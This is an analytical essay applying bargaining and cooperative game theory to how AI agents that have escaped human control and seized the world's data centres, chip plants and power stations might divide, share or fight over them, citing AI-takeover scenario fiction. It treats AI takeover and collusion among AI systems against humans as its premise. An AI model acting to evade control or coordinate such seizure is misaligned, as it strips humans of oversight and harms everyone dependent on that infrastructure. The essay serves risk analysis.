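# Do Compute, Chip Plants and Power Lose Value When Divided? Increasing Returns and Bargaining Among Victorious AI Agents

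## Why hardware that can be split may still be worth more whole

A process has increasing returns to scale when doubling its inputs more than doubles the value it produces. Halving the inputs then leaves less than half the value, so dividing an asset of this kind can reduce its total value. If two owners cut a railway at its midpoint, for example, each may be left with a line that barely covers its costs, whereas they could split a sum of money without loss. If the loss is large enough, each owner might prefer a gamble on the whole to a certain half.

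Suppose that several AI agents with different goals have together won control of the data centres that AI systems run on, the fabrication plants ("fabs") that make their chips, and the power stations that supply both. The agents must now settle who gets what. Fighting over the hardware would destroy part of it, but dividing it might also destroy value, since the parts may work less well apart. Whether a division is worth agreeing to depends on which loss is larger.

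### A hypothetical settlement

Bargaining among victorious AIs is hypothetical, but writers on AI risk have described it in stories. In one ending of *AI 2027*, an American AI and its Chinese counterpart have both escaped human control. Their goals differ, but neither wants a war, so they agree to be replaced by a successor they design together. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three AIs divide outer space, with one getting half and the others a quarter each. A new system that all three helped design enforces the bargain and runs on most of the world's AI chips.

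The agents in both stories keep the hardware under one system and share its eventual benefits instead of dividing the data centres. This arrangement depends on a successor that every party trusts, and even in the 2026 story the AIs are not entirely sure they have built one. That story's author also calls the branch where the deal collapses plausible, and explains that the branch where it holds was easier to model. The stories show what a settlement might look like, but they are not evidence that agents would reach one.

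Agents in this position would have mixed motives, meaning that their goals would be neither identical nor completely opposed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes most real strategic interactions this way. Here every agent wants the power stations to keep running but also wants more of the electricity. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that even ordinary trade depends on property, contract and agency law, that humans built these institutions for humans, and that AI agents do not yet have the registration and legal identity that such law relies on. Agents that had displaced human governments would also have removed the existing courts, so any division would hold only if the parties preferred keeping it to breaking it.

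Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* extends James Fearon's 1995 account of why rational states fight. One reason it lists for why rational AI agents might also fight is that they can neither divide the prize nor settle by chance who gets it.

### Value as a function of the share held

Let x be the share of the hardware that an agent holds, between 0 and 1, and let V(x) be the value of what that share produces when the agent runs it alone. Value here means output measured on a common scale, such as useful computation or finished chips. It doesn't include how much an agent cares about that output, which could differ greatly between two agents that get the same work out of a cluster.

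A simple rule is V(x) = x^k, where k is the scale exponent. With k equal to 1, returns are constant and half of the hardware produces half of the value. A k below 1 means decreasing returns, and a k above 1 means increasing returns. The partition loss is the share of the whole's value that disappears when the owners split the asset and run the parts separately:

partition loss = 1 − (summed value of the parts ÷ value of the whole)

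For an even split between two agents, the rule gives a loss of 1 − 2^(1−k). The numbers below are invented, with the whole worth 100.

| Returns to scale | k | Value of one half | Value of both halves | Partition loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | 0.8 | 57 | 115 | −15% |
| Constant | 1 | 50 | 100 | 0% |
| Mildly increasing | 1.2 | 44 | 87 | 13% |
| Strongly increasing | 2 | 25 | 50 | 50% |

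A negative loss means the halves are worth more apart than together. The owner of such an asset would normally have split it already, so negative losses should be rare among assets still run as one unit.

The loss grows when more parties share the asset. With k at 2, three equal shares lose 67 per cent. Uneven shares lose less than even ones. An 80/20 split at the same k loses 32 per cent, because the larger holder keeps most of the advantage of size. Two agents therefore waste the most value by dividing such an asset evenly, even though an even split might look like the natural compromise between equals.

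No real asset has the same k at every size. In most industries, average cost falls as a plant grows, then levels off at an output economists call the minimum efficient scale. A site four times that size can lose half its capacity without its average cost rising much, but a site exactly that size cannot.

Difficulty coordinating also limits how large human organisations grow. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) argues that fixed costs and network effects already favour size, and that companies stop growing largely because coordination costs rise faster than headcount. A company staffed by copies of one AI with one set of aims would escape most of those costs. Hadfield and Koh likewise observe that the obstacles to endless firm growth, such as slow communication and a dislike of work, seem intrinsic to humans. Both arguments lack measurements, but if they are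 right, figures from human companies will tend to understate how much AI agents would lose by dividing.

### Where the loss comes from

One reason hardware can lose value when divided is that each owner must repeat a fixed amount of work that a single owner would do only once. Suppose the hardware can do 100 units of computing, and training a model takes 10, which leaves 90 for using it. If two agents have 50 units each and both train an equivalent model, each has 40 left. Their total of 80 is 11 per cent less than a single owner would have. If training took 40 units, a single owner would have 60 left and the two agents only 20 between them, a loss of two thirds.

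In practice, each agent could cut the computing it uses for training and accept a weaker model. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* analyzes this trade-off. It assumes that running twice as many copies doubles the output, and that a developer can make up for a tenfold cut in training by using 10^c times as much computing to run the model, for some constant c. Output is then proportional to I × T^c, where T is the computing used to train the model and I is the computing used to run it. Doubling the stock of chips doubles both I and T, so output rises by a factor of 2^(1+c), which makes k equal to 1 + c. Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is exactly 1, half of the chips would produce a quarter of the output, as in the bottom row of the table.

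The trade-off between training and running a model works over only a few orders of magnitude. It stops, and k falls back to 1, once further training no longer improves performance on the task. Epoch AI also leaves out the fall in prices that extra output would cause.

Division can also waste value when investment is lumpy, meaning that some capacity comes only in large units, such as a lithography machine (the tool that prints circuits onto silicon), a reactor or a dam. *Slices and Lumps* (Fennell, 2019), a legal scholar's study of how people divide and combine resources, gives computing capacity as an example. If two agents share three identical plants and insist on strict equality, one plant stands idle and a third of the value is lost. With 101 plants, they lose less than 1 per cent. In both cases the agents could avoid the waste by giving the odd plant to one side, perhaps with a side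 payment to the other. The obstacle is fairness. Young (1994), in *Dividing the Indivisible*, thinks fairness is the main reason indivisible things cause conflict, since people who feel unjustly treated get angry enough to fight. Whether AI agents would react this way is an open question.

Division can destroy more value when a project has a threshold. Fennell's standard example is a bridge, which is worthless with one section missing. Similarly, a computing project that needs 60 per cent of the world's chips to produce anything is worth nothing to two agents with 50 per cent each. A smooth curve such as x^k describes this badly, because the value stays at zero until the threshold and then jumps. A 60/40 split would be enough to preserve the project, but only for one of the agents.

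### One dam and many data centres

A dam is physically indivisible because nobody can take half of it away and generate power with it. Most of the hardware in question can be physically split. Workers could move half the servers in a data centre to another site, for example. But if the two halves then handled a large training job much less well than the original cluster, the cluster would be indivisible in practice.

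Young uses the word in this second sense. Young observes that almost everything can be divided somehow, and that calling a thing indivisible usually means it loses much of its value when divided. A wall through Jerusalem would divide the city and ruin it. Fennell (2021) reads the word the same way in *Visibility and Indivisibility*. On this view indivisibility is a matter of degree, measured by the partition loss. Engineering can sometimes reduce that loss with enough labour. Fennell's earlier book describes a cruise ship whose owners cut it in two to insert a new midsection, which added about 12 per cent to its passenger capacity and took roughly 450,000 worker-hours.

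In the AI Futures Project's 2026 story, governments enforce a treaty by cutting the high-speed cables between the processors that remain in service. Every chip survives and can still answer users' requests, but large-scale training becomes impossible. How much value the hardware loses when divided therefore depends on what it is used for.

The world has many data centres and power stations and a fair number of chip plants, so agents can divide them by sharing out whole units. Fennell notes that economists often ignore indivisibility for this reason: "At a large enough scale, lumps come out in the wash." Some of the hardware is also already scattered. The fictional scenario *AI 2027* assumes that the United States holds 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power but could easily pool only 50 per cent, because the rest is in small clusters, tied up in critical uses or otherwise hard to gather.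 Giving a small, distant cluster to a rival would not reduce the performance of a large one.

Young describes a real negotiation that got around increasing returns by allocating whole units. During the Law of the Sea talks of the 1970s, poorer countries wanted a share of the minerals on the ocean floor, but only large mining operations could be profitable. The conference adopted a rule that a company applying to mine had to develop two parallel sites, and an international enterprise acting for the developing countries would choose one of them, so each side had a whole site to work.

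The difficulty is therefore greatest where there are few units, or where the units depend on one another. Ten data centres used together for a single training run are closer to one asset than to ten. A fab produces nothing without electricity, so an agent that took all the fabs and left its rival all the power stations would still need the rival's power to run them, even though no individual facility had been split.

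### Dividing the hardware, the hours or the output

Cutting an asset up is only one way to share it. Young lists eight options for two heirs with one valuable painting: they can cut it in two, toss a coin, take turns, hold it in common, give it away or destroy it, sell it and split the money, compensate whoever goes without, or award it to the heir with the better claim. Some of these suit AI agents poorly. For example, agents that together control all the hardware have no outside buyer to sell it to. Compensation is more workable, and Game Theory 101's *Issue Indivisibility*, a short teaching note, argues that indivisible issues explain war in theory but not in practice because side payments are possible.

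The agents can divide productive hardware in three main ways. They can split the machines themselves, which incurs the partition loss. They can divide the time, with each agent running the whole cluster in alternate months. This keeps the cluster at full size, but each agent has to hand it over at the end of its month. Or they can keep the plant whole and divide the megawatt-hours or finished chips it produces, as joint owners of a business do. Sharing output avoids the partition loss but not the problem of custody, since whoever physically controls the plant could stop deliveries.

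Output is easier to divide when it can be copied. Electricity, chips and computing time are rival goods, so what one agent uses is unavailable to the other. A trained model or a chip design is non-rival, because both agents can have a complete copy. Under Epoch AI's formula with c equal to 1, two agents that train separately on half of the chips each would lose half of their combined output. If they instead pool their chips for training, copy the finished model and run it separately, each gets the full benefit of T with half of I. Each then produces half of the original output, so there is no combined loss.

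That result requires a model that both sides are willing to use. An agent may fear that its rival has hidden something in a jointly trained system, or may want a model with its own goals built in. Without joint training, the loss from division would appear gradually, because both agents can copy every existing model on the day of the split. The loss would grow as each trained successors on fewer chips, so a measurement taken soon after the split would understate it.

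### What can serve as evidence

Nobody can observe such a settlement, so all the evidence about it is indirect. Bargaining theory can show which losses the agents should compare and which agreements could hold, but it cannot provide a value for k. Training experiments come closest to providing one, because researchers can run the same job on one cluster and on several poorly connected ones. But these experiments cover only one use of the hardware, usually at a smaller scale than the largest commercial runs.

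AI companies provide evidence at full scale, but it is much harder to interpret because a company with fewer chips also differs from its rivals in staff, data and strategy, and can learn from what they publish. Cost data on fabs and power stations allow direct comparisons between plants of different sizes, but humans built and managed all of those plants, and a higher cost per chip is not the same as a lower value to the holder.

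Bargaining experiments show how people behave when dividing a prize reduces its value, but the stakes are small, and Hadfield and Koh caution against treating AI agents as if they were human. The stakes were higher in historical cases where allies fell out or parted and had to decide what to do with shared plants and programmes. But such cases are few, and the partners usually had several disputes at once, so it is hard to tell how much the loss of value from dividing a plant affected the outcome.

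## Bargaining theory: when splitting an asset is worse than fighting over it

A fight over a prize usually destroys part of it, so two rivals who can foresee roughly how the fight would go have a reason to agree on terms beforehand and keep what it would have destroyed. This makes it puzzling that rational states ever go to war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives a simple model of this puzzle.

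### The bargaining range

In Fearon's example, two people divide $100. Either can refuse to bargain and start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. The fight is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less the $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. The bargaining range runs from about 30/70 to 70/30.

More generally, suppose A wins a fight with probability p, and fighting causes the two sides losses of cA and cB, as fractions of the prize, whoever wins. Both then prefer to fighting any agreement that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB. This range is cA + cB wide. If A grows stronger, the range moves in A's favour but does not shrink, so a weak party settles for less instead of fighting.

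The result rests on three assumptions. There is a true probability of victory, even if the parties estimate it differently. Neither party likes gambling for its own sake. And the parties can divide the prize in any proportion.

Fearon points out that war can be rational if the last assumption fails and the prize can't be divided. Suppose the prize is a throne worth $100 to either side. Fighting for it is worth $30 to each side, and giving it up is worth nothing, so neither side will give way. Both would prefer any split that gave each of them more than $30, but the throne can't be split.

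Fearon doubts that indivisibility explains many wars. Most disputes cover several issues, so a party that loses on one can gain on another. Parties can also pay each other, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. In 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Parties can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts. Where states don't use these methods, Fearon suspects that domestic politics is the reason. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over the Spanish throne, and the two candidates could in principle have reigned in alternate years, but that would have broken too many conventions to be workable at home. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* agrees with Fearon that some compromise is normally possible, even if it means drawing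 lots.

Victorious AI agents would probably have no public to answer to, which removes the obstacle Fearon describes. But they might have trouble paying each other. Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining Versus Fighting*, notes that compensation fails if there is no money or substitute for it, if the buyer cannot raise enough, or if the owner would not exchange the object for anything. Agents contesting all the computing, chip plants and power at once have little else to pay with. The buyer would have to pay from future output, and the seller would have to trust it to do so.

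### When half is worth too little

Skaperdas connects hardware that is indivisible only in practice to a strictly indivisible asset such as a throne: "Indivisibility is a limiting case of increasing returns." Skaperdas gives the example of a plain or valley that is worth more to one state than to several, because a single state can run one irrigation and transport network across it. Skaperdas shows that if returns are increasing and fighting does no damage, both sides prefer the risk of war to dividing the inputs according to their chances of winning, and no other division satisfies both.

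Damage makes settlement easier, and the question is how much damage it takes. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses a version of Fearon's model that suits productive assets, because the cost of fighting is damage to the prize itself. A wins with probability p, B wins otherwise, and the fight destroys a fraction d of the value. If the whole is worth 1, fighting is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. A physical split that gives A a share x, worth V(x), is acceptable to both if

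V(x) ≥ p(1 − d) and V(1 − x) ≥ (1 − p)(1 − d).

At even odds, each agent needs a share worth at least (1 − d)/2. In any division one of them gets half of the hardware or less, so if half isn't worth enough, no division will satisfy both. The condition is therefore V(½) ≥ (1 − d)/2, which rearranges to

1 − 2V(½) ≤ d.

The left-hand side is the partition loss of equal halves. So at even odds, some split is at least as good as fighting for both agents if and only if that loss is no greater than the share of value the fight would destroy. This holds for any V that never falls as hardware is added.

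Suppose two agents can split or fight over hardware worth 100 as a whole. The scale exponent k is 1.5, each agent is equally likely to win a fight, and fighting destroys 20 per cent of the value. Half of the hardware is worth 100 × 0.5^1.5, or about 35. The winner of a fight would have 80, so fighting is worth 40 on average to each agent, and each would rather fight than take half. An agent would need about 54 per cent of the hardware for its share to be worth 40, and they cannot both have that much.

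Powell explains that a rational state normally prefers making concessions to a rival over fighting it, because the state that concedes gains whatever the fight would have destroyed. That reasoning fails here because avoiding the fight saves 20, but dividing the hardware wastes 29.

### How high k can go

Under the rule V(x) = x^k, splitting an asset into equal halves loses 1 − 2^(1−k) of its value. If the odds of winning a fight are even and fighting would destroy a share d of the value, no physical split is better for both sides than fighting once k exceeds 1 − log₂(1 − d), which is about 1.32 when d is 20 per cent.

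The limit on k is higher when one agent is likely to win. A accepts no less than a share of [p(1 − d)]^(1/k) of the hardware, and B no less than [(1 − p)(1 − d)]^(1/k), so they can agree on a split if these two shares add up to 1 or less. At odds of nine to one, with d still at 20 per cent, they can agree up to a k of about 1.53, because an uneven split loses less value than an even one. With k at 1.5, the stronger agent needs 80.3 per cent of the hardware and the weaker 18.6 per cent, leaving about 1 per cent to spare. The weaker agent's share is nearly twice its one-in-ten chance of winning because a small share produces so little.

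So far d has been a share of the value, but what a fight destroys more directly is hardware, and increasing returns magnify that damage. If a fight destroys 20 per cent of the machines and k is 1.5, the winner is left with only about 72 per cent of the original value. At even odds, an even split is now at least as good as fighting if 0.5^k ≥ 0.5 × 0.8^k, which holds up to a k of about 1.47. At 1.5, fighting is slightly better, with an expected 35.8 per cent of the original value for each side against 35.4 per cent from splitting. If a fight destroys half of the hardware or more, an even split is always at least as good as fighting, because even the winner would end up with no more than half.

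| Share lost in a fight | Highest k: value lost, even odds | Highest k: value lost, nine to one | Highest k: hardware lost, even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| 20% | 1.32 | 1.53 | 1.47 |
| 30% | 1.51 | 1.79 | 2.06 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 2.38 | no limit |

Epoch AI's rough estimate for training and running models puts k at about 2. If that were right for the hardware as a whole, two equally strong agents would accept an even split only if fighting would destroy at least half of the value, which corresponds to losing about 29 per cent of the hardware.

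These limits apply to agents that care only about expected output. An agent that dislikes risk will accept a smaller certain share. If its satisfaction rises with output to the power 0.8, which represents mild risk aversion, it prefers the split in the example where k is 1.5 and fighting destroys 20 per cent of the value. The certain half scores 17.3 and the fight 16.7. An agent that likes risk would need a larger share, and Clifton lists risk-seeking among the preferences that would make AI agents more prone to conflict.

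### Long fights and guarded settlements

The comparison also treats the fight as instantaneous. In *Stall Wars* (Spaniel, Bils and Judd 2020), fighting takes time, and each side uses whatever it holds until the end. The Tamil Tigers, for example, governed their own territory for more than two decades before losing Sri Lanka's civil war. In the model, war can be rational even over a perfectly divisible prize if an impatient side holds a large share during the fighting and a patient side is likely to win eventually. The impatient side wants compensation for the years of use it would give up, the patient side wants compensation for giving up its likely victory, and together these demands may exceed the whole prize. If both sides are equally patient, a settlement always exists.

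Maintaining a settlement also takes resources. In a long-run model by Skaperdas, war permanently destroys a share d of the resource but ends the rivalry. A settlement preserves the resource, but both sides must keep arming to protect their bargaining positions because they cannot make a binding agreement to disarm. Let δ be the value today of one unit of output in the next period. War breaks out when (1 − d)/d is greater than 2(1 − δ)/δ. If d is 20 per cent, this holds for any δ above one third, so all but very impatient rivals would fight, even though this resource loses no value when divided.

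The result depends on victory ending the rivalry for good, which it wouldn't do if a third agent were waiting. Still, the value lost to guarding a share adds to the partition loss. With k at 1.2, each half of the hardware is worth 43.5 and fighting is worth 40, so fighting becomes better than splitting once guarding takes more than 3.5 from each agent's half.

### Projects with a threshold

Any split of the hardware leaves at least one agent without the 60 per cent that the project needs. That agent gets nothing, so it would rather fight if it has any chance of winning. If the project is worth 100 and fighting destroys 20 per cent of that value, even a one-in-ten chance of winning makes fighting worth 8 to it.

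War damage deters agents from fighting over such a project only if it would leave the winner with less than the 60 per cent of the hardware that the project needs. A fight that destroys 20 per cent leaves the winner with enough, so the project loses none of its value. If the fight would destroy more than 40 per cent, even the winner could not carry out the project, so neither agent has anything to gain from fighting.

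In practice the hardware would have other uses. Suppose the project accounts for 60 of the 100, and the other 40 comes from ordinary work that divides without loss. If A takes 60 per cent of the hardware, it gets 84 and B gets 16. A fight at even odds that destroys 20 per cent of the value is worth 40 to B, so B refuses the split. It would accept only if its chance of winning were one in five or lower. A threshold project thus rules out a physical split between equals but may allow one between a strong agent and a weak one.

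### Powell's lottery

Powell argues that indivisibility cannot explain war, even when the prize is physically impossible to divide. Fighting over such a prize is in effect a lottery that A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, but the fight destroys a fraction d of the prize. The two sides could instead agree to a lottery with the same odds that destroys nothing. A's expected payoff would rise from p(1 − d) to p, and B's from (1 − p)(1 − d) to 1 − p, so both gain as long as fighting destroys anything.

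In the example with k at 1.5, an even lottery is worth 50 to each agent, compared with 40 for fighting and 35 for splitting. The lottery's value does not depend on the scale exponent, because the asset stays whole. The same is true of threshold projects. Powell adds that the argument also holds for parties that like risk, since the lottery offers them the same gamble as fighting without the damage.

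Powell concludes that a bargaining range always exists, and that the obstacle is the parties' inability to commit to the result. Similarly, two firms in a contract dispute would both rather pay for binding arbitration than for a trial, if their chances are about the same, but only if the loser can't then go to court anyway. Spaniel and colleagues agree, arguing that a weighted coin flip would resolve a dispute over an indivisible asset, but that the parties can't credibly promise to honour the result.

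Powell was responding to several authors who give indivisibility more weight. Toft explains ethnic violence through territory that the parties regard as indivisible. Hassner argues that people often see sacred places this way, and that territory comes to seem less divisible the longer a dispute over it lasts. Goddard, in *Uncommon Ground* (2006), attributes the appearance of indivisibility to negotiators justifying their claims in ways that make it hard for either side to recognise the other's. In these accounts, the problem lies mainly in people's attitudes, which might change. Two AI agents with no attachment to a chip plant would avoid that problem, but the plant would still be less productive if they divided it.

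Clifton still lists indivisibility separately, for agents that can bind themselves but have no way to randomise. AI agents should seldom lack a way to do so. For example, each could submit a sealed random number, and they could add the two after opening both.

### Whether the agents agree on the odds

Powell's argument assumes complete information, so both sides have the same estimate of p. If each agent instead thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, each values the fight at 48 and still prefers an even lottery, which is worth 50. If each puts its chance at 70 per cent, the fight seems worth 56 to both, and no lottery can satisfy them. In general, some lottery is acceptable to both as long as their estimates sum to no more than 1/(1 − d), or 125 per cent when d is 20 per cent. Modest overconfidence therefore doesn't rule out a lottery unless fighting would do very little damage.

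Fearon argues that rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement has to come from private information. This information is hard to share credibly because each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Clifton suggests that AI agents could handle this problem better than states. An agent could reveal its strength and its secret weapons on condition that the other commits not to exploit what it learns, and the two could then hold a lottery that matches each side's true odds of winning a fight. But this solves the information problem only for agents that can already make binding commitments.

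The agents must also agree on the odds of the lottery. If each has an even chance of winning a fight that would destroy 20 per cent of the asset's value, both would accept any lottery that gives A between a 40 and a 60 per cent chance. Clifton warns that agents with several acceptable deals may each commit in advance to one that favours them, and that these commitments may be incompatible. For example, A and B might each commit to accepting no less than a 55 per cent chance. A greater ability to make commitments would not prevent this and could make it worse.

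### Why the loser would accept

Suppose the agents draw lots for everything and B loses. If B still has its forces, fighting is worth 40 to it, as it was before the draw, and conceding is worth nothing. B therefore attacks unless something binds it to the result, and A can foresee this. Coin-flip experiments can show whether people honour a result that goes against them, but an agent that cares only about output would need a reason to honour it.

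That reason depends partly on what the loser still has to lose. In Fearon's example, each side pays $20 to fight, so the loser of a lottery would give up if its chance of winning a fight had fallen below one in five. In Powell's model, fighting damages only the prize. A loser that has already given up the prize risks nothing more by fighting, so it would fight if it had any chance of winning. Agents could try to change this by disarming before the lottery, or by each depositing something valuable that it forfeits if it attacks. Both arrangements need a custodian that neither agent can overpower, and no such custodian exists when the agents control all the hardware between them.

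AI agents may have ways to bind themselves that states lack. Clifton suggests that they could let a rival inspect copies of them until it was satisfied about their commitments. But early systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can prove their intentions, or may fall behind while they make themselves easier to inspect. Agents that had already won control of the world's hardware might be past that stage. Even then, some agents may be too complex for anyone to verify what they would do, and greater general ability would not be enough to solve that problem.

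A lottery is easier to enforce when it is split into smaller draws. Suppose two agents draw lots for ten independent plants worth 10 each, one plant at a time. An agent that loses the first draw still expects 45 from the other nine, more than the 40 it would get by fighting for everything. After three straight losses it expects only 35 and has a reason to break the deal. But independent plants are also the easiest to divide, since each agent could take five, worth 50, without a draw. Lotteries are most useful for a single large asset, where the loser also has the strongest reason to break the deal.

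### What the partition loss still decides

Even if commitment is the real obstacle, the partition loss matters, because some settlements need much more commitment than others. A physical split leaves each agent in control of its own share, so it can hold without any promise if each share is worth more than an attack. With k at 1.2 and 20 per cent damage, each agent has 43.5 and would expect 40 from attacking, so neither has a reason to attack. An even lottery would be worth 50 to each, but agents that couldn't trust each other to honour it might still choose the split and give up 6.5 each.

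With k at 1.5, that choice is no longer available. Each half is worth 35, so even if the agents agreed to the split, both would have a reason to break it. They could still hold a lottery or run the hardware jointly, but either option requires each agent to believe that the other will keep its word or cannot break it. Powell is right that agreements better than fighting still exist, but increasing returns can remove the physical split, the one agreement that might have held without outside enforcement.

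Even a partition loss smaller than the war damage reduces the margin by which settling is better than fighting. If attacking first improves an agent's chances, a settlement has to be worth more than fighting at those better odds. With constant returns and 20 per cent damage, each half is worth 50, and neither agent would attack unless striking first gave it more than a 62.5 per cent chance of winning. With k at 1.2, a chance of just over 54 per cent is enough. The smaller margin also leaves less room for later shifts in power. Powell considers such shifts a main cause of war, and dividing the chips could itself produce one.

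## Cooperation theory: joint ownership, shared output and buyouts

If two halves of an asset are together worth less than the whole, its owners lose value by dividing it. In the example where k is 1.5 and a fight destroys 20 per cent of the value, each agent gets 35 from an even split and 40 on average from fighting. If they run the hardware jointly and share the proceeds equally, each gets 50. Joint operation therefore yields 29 more in total than a split, which equals the partition loss.

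The gain from joint operation over fighting depends on what a fight would destroy. If it would destroy 20 per cent of the value, each agent gains 10 from joint operation, whatever k is. If it would destroy 20 per cent of the machines, the gain rises from 10 at constant returns to about 14 at a k of 1.5, because the winner would be left with fewer machines, each of which produces less. Increasing returns can therefore both rule out a physical split and make a joint settlement more attractive.

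### When no group gains by leaving

Cooperative game theory studies how groups divide what they produce together. It gives each group S a value v(S), which is what its members can get on their own. A game is superadditive if separate groups never lose by merging. It is convex if an agent never adds less to a large group than it would to a smaller group within it. Formally, for any groups S and T,

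v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T).

Hardware with increasing returns fits this description. Suppose three agents each hold a third of the hardware and k is 1.5. One agent alone produces 19, two together produce 54, and all three produce 100. An agent adds 19 on its own, 35 by joining one other and 46 by joining two.

The core of a game is the set of divisions that no member or subgroup can improve on by leaving. In some games the core is empty, so whatever the members agree, some group would do better by leaving. Shapley (1971), in *Cores of convex games*, proved that a convex game always has a non-empty core. Oyama (2023), in *Cores of Convex Games*, a set of lecture notes on Shapley's paper, gives a short proof. The agents join one at a time, and each is paid what it adds on arrival, here 19, 35 and 46. Each member of any subgroup joins at least as many others this way as it would if only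 the subgroup joined in the same order. Because the game is convex, the member also adds at least as much, so the subgroup receives at least what it could produce by itself. The average of these payments over every possible order is called the Shapley value, and it also lies in the core of a convex game. Here it gives each agent a third of the total.

Convexity can fail when the agents hold different kinds of hardware. Suppose one agent owns all the power stations, two others each own half the chips, and output is proportional to power^0.6 × chips^0.6. Doubling both inputs more than doubles output, so returns are increasing. But the first chip owner to join the power owner raises output from zero to 66, and the second adds only 34. Inarra and Usategui (1993) showed that the Shapley value still lies in the core for some production games of this type. Here it gives the power owner 55 and each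 chip owner 22, and no group could do better by leaving.

These results assume that a departing group takes only its own hardware, but armed agents might take more. If three equal agents had a total value of 100 to divide, any two were certain to defeat the third, and an attack destroyed 20 per cent of the value, each pair could get 80 by attacking. No matter how the three divide the 100, some pair gets no more than 67 and would rather attack. The core is then empty, even though joint production is as valuable as before. Two agents don't face this problem because neither has an ally to attack with. For them the core is any division of the joint output that gives each at least 40.

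### Sharing the output

The simplest joint arrangement is to keep the plant whole and divide what it makes. The agents have to agree on what to produce, and each must be able to check the total output. An agent outside the plant can count the chips it receives but may not know how many the plant made.

Sharing output avoids the partition loss only if the output itself divides without loss. Two agents that run one fab jointly and take half of the chips each save the cost of a second fab. But if they then build separate clusters, and computing has a k of 1.5, each cluster is still worth only 35. To avoid that loss, they must keep pooling until they produce something that divides well, such as a trained model that both can copy.

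Shared output also weakens the incentive to invest. An upgrade that costs 6 and adds 10 to output is worth making, but an agent entitled to half would receive only 5 of that and would not pay for the upgrade alone. The agents can share the cost, but they must then agree on every upgrade. The incentive is even weaker if an agent expects the other to decide later who gets the gains, a situation economists call the hold-up problem.

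### Taking turns

Agents that time-share a cluster each use all of it in turn, but they get no more computing than if they split it in half. A cluster that performs 100 units of work an hour performs 876,000 in a year. An agent gets 438,000 of those units whether it has the whole cluster for six months or half of it for twelve.

If value depends on total computing, taking turns recovers none of the value lost by dividing the hardware. Under Epoch AI's formula with c equal to 1, each agent produces a quarter of the original output whether the agents divide the hardware or take turns using all of it.

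Taking turns helps when a job needs many chips at once or has to finish quickly. During its turn, either agent could run the project that needs 60 per cent of the chips. A training run that would take a year on half of the cluster takes six months on all of it, but the agent must keep some other hardware if it wants to use the model before its next turn.

Longer turns allow larger projects and waste less time on handovers. If each handover takes two days, monthly turns lose about 7 per cent of the time and yearly turns about half a per cent. But longer turns also increase the advantage of going first. If each agent values a unit of output next year at 0.9 of a unit now, the agent that goes first with yearly turns gets 53 per cent of the total value.

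Long turns also give the holder more time to prepare to keep the cluster when its turn ends. The other agent may be especially weak if it runs on the same machines, since it would have to shut down or shrink during its rival's turn and rely on the rival to restart it. If each agent instead had half of the cluster all year, it could at least keep itself running.

### Buying the other side out

In a buyout, one agent takes the whole asset and pays the other for its share. The asset keeps its full value, and the agents have no joint operation to manage. A buyout is especially useful if one agent values the hardware more, perhaps because its goals need more computing. But neither knows the other's valuation, and each has a reason to misstate its own.

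Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, asked when partners can overcome this problem. In their model, each partner knows its own valuation but only the distribution from which the others' are drawn. They looked for a procedure that always gives the asset to the partner who values it most, needs no outside money, and leaves every partner expecting to do at least as well as by keeping its share. Such a procedure always exists if the shares are equal, and never if one partner owns everything. With two partners, and valuations equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, it exists as long as the larger share is at most 79 per cent.

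For two equal partners, the procedure is a sealed auction in which the higher bidder takes the asset and pays the other the difference between their bids. Suppose valuations can range from 0 to 100, and A values the asset at 80 and B at 40. If both bid in their own interest, A bids 32 and B bids 8, so A takes the asset and pays B 24. A gains 56, compared with 40 from its half share, and B gets 24, compared with 20. If the shares are unequal, a side payment before the auction compensates the larger owner.

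The result is also an argument against lotteries, which may award the asset to the party that values it less. The winner becomes the sole owner, and no procedure can then guarantee an efficient resale. The US communications regulator had proposed allocating cellular telephone franchises by lottery, and Cramton and colleagues suggested that the applicants would do better to pool their chances and bid among themselves. AI agents that valued the hardware differently could likewise do better than a lottery, even one that used up no resources, provided they could pay each other.

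### What could serve as payment

The auction requires every partner to have enough money for any payment it might owe, and agents whose wealth comes almost entirely from the disputed hardware may not have enough. Suppose the hardware produces 1 unit of value a year and the discount factor is 0.9. Its current and future output is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. If each agent is equally likely to win a fight, and fighting destroys 20 per cent of that value, fighting is worth 4 to each. A seller would therefore want at least four years' worth of the total output, but a buyer paying from current production has only one year's worth.

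Baliga and Sjöström (2013) model this problem in *Bargaining and War*. A rich country has a productive asset that it cannot hand over in peacetime, such as the skills of its engineers. It can pay a poorer rival only from current output, and it cannot borrow because no lender could force it to repay. If the asset is valuable enough compared with current output, no payment it can make satisfies the rival, and war follows even though both sides have complete information. The result is similar if the country can hand over the asset only as a whole, because it would rather fight than give up everything.

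The Coase theorem holds that parties who can bargain freely will reach the arrangement with the greatest total value. Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay, in *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*, stress that this requires some means of payment. In their example, the World Trade Organization had ruled US cotton subsidies illegal, and the United States kept the subsidies but agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year. In their model, if states cannot pay each other, the outcome depends on their relative power and usually wastes some value.

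AI agents might pay with stocks of finished chips, but these are small compared with decades of future production. They could offer copies of models and chip designs, though a seller with no hardware could not use them. They could make concessions elsewhere, such as giving up claims to land or outer space. A promise of future output might be worth enough, but the seller would again have to trust the buyer to keep it.

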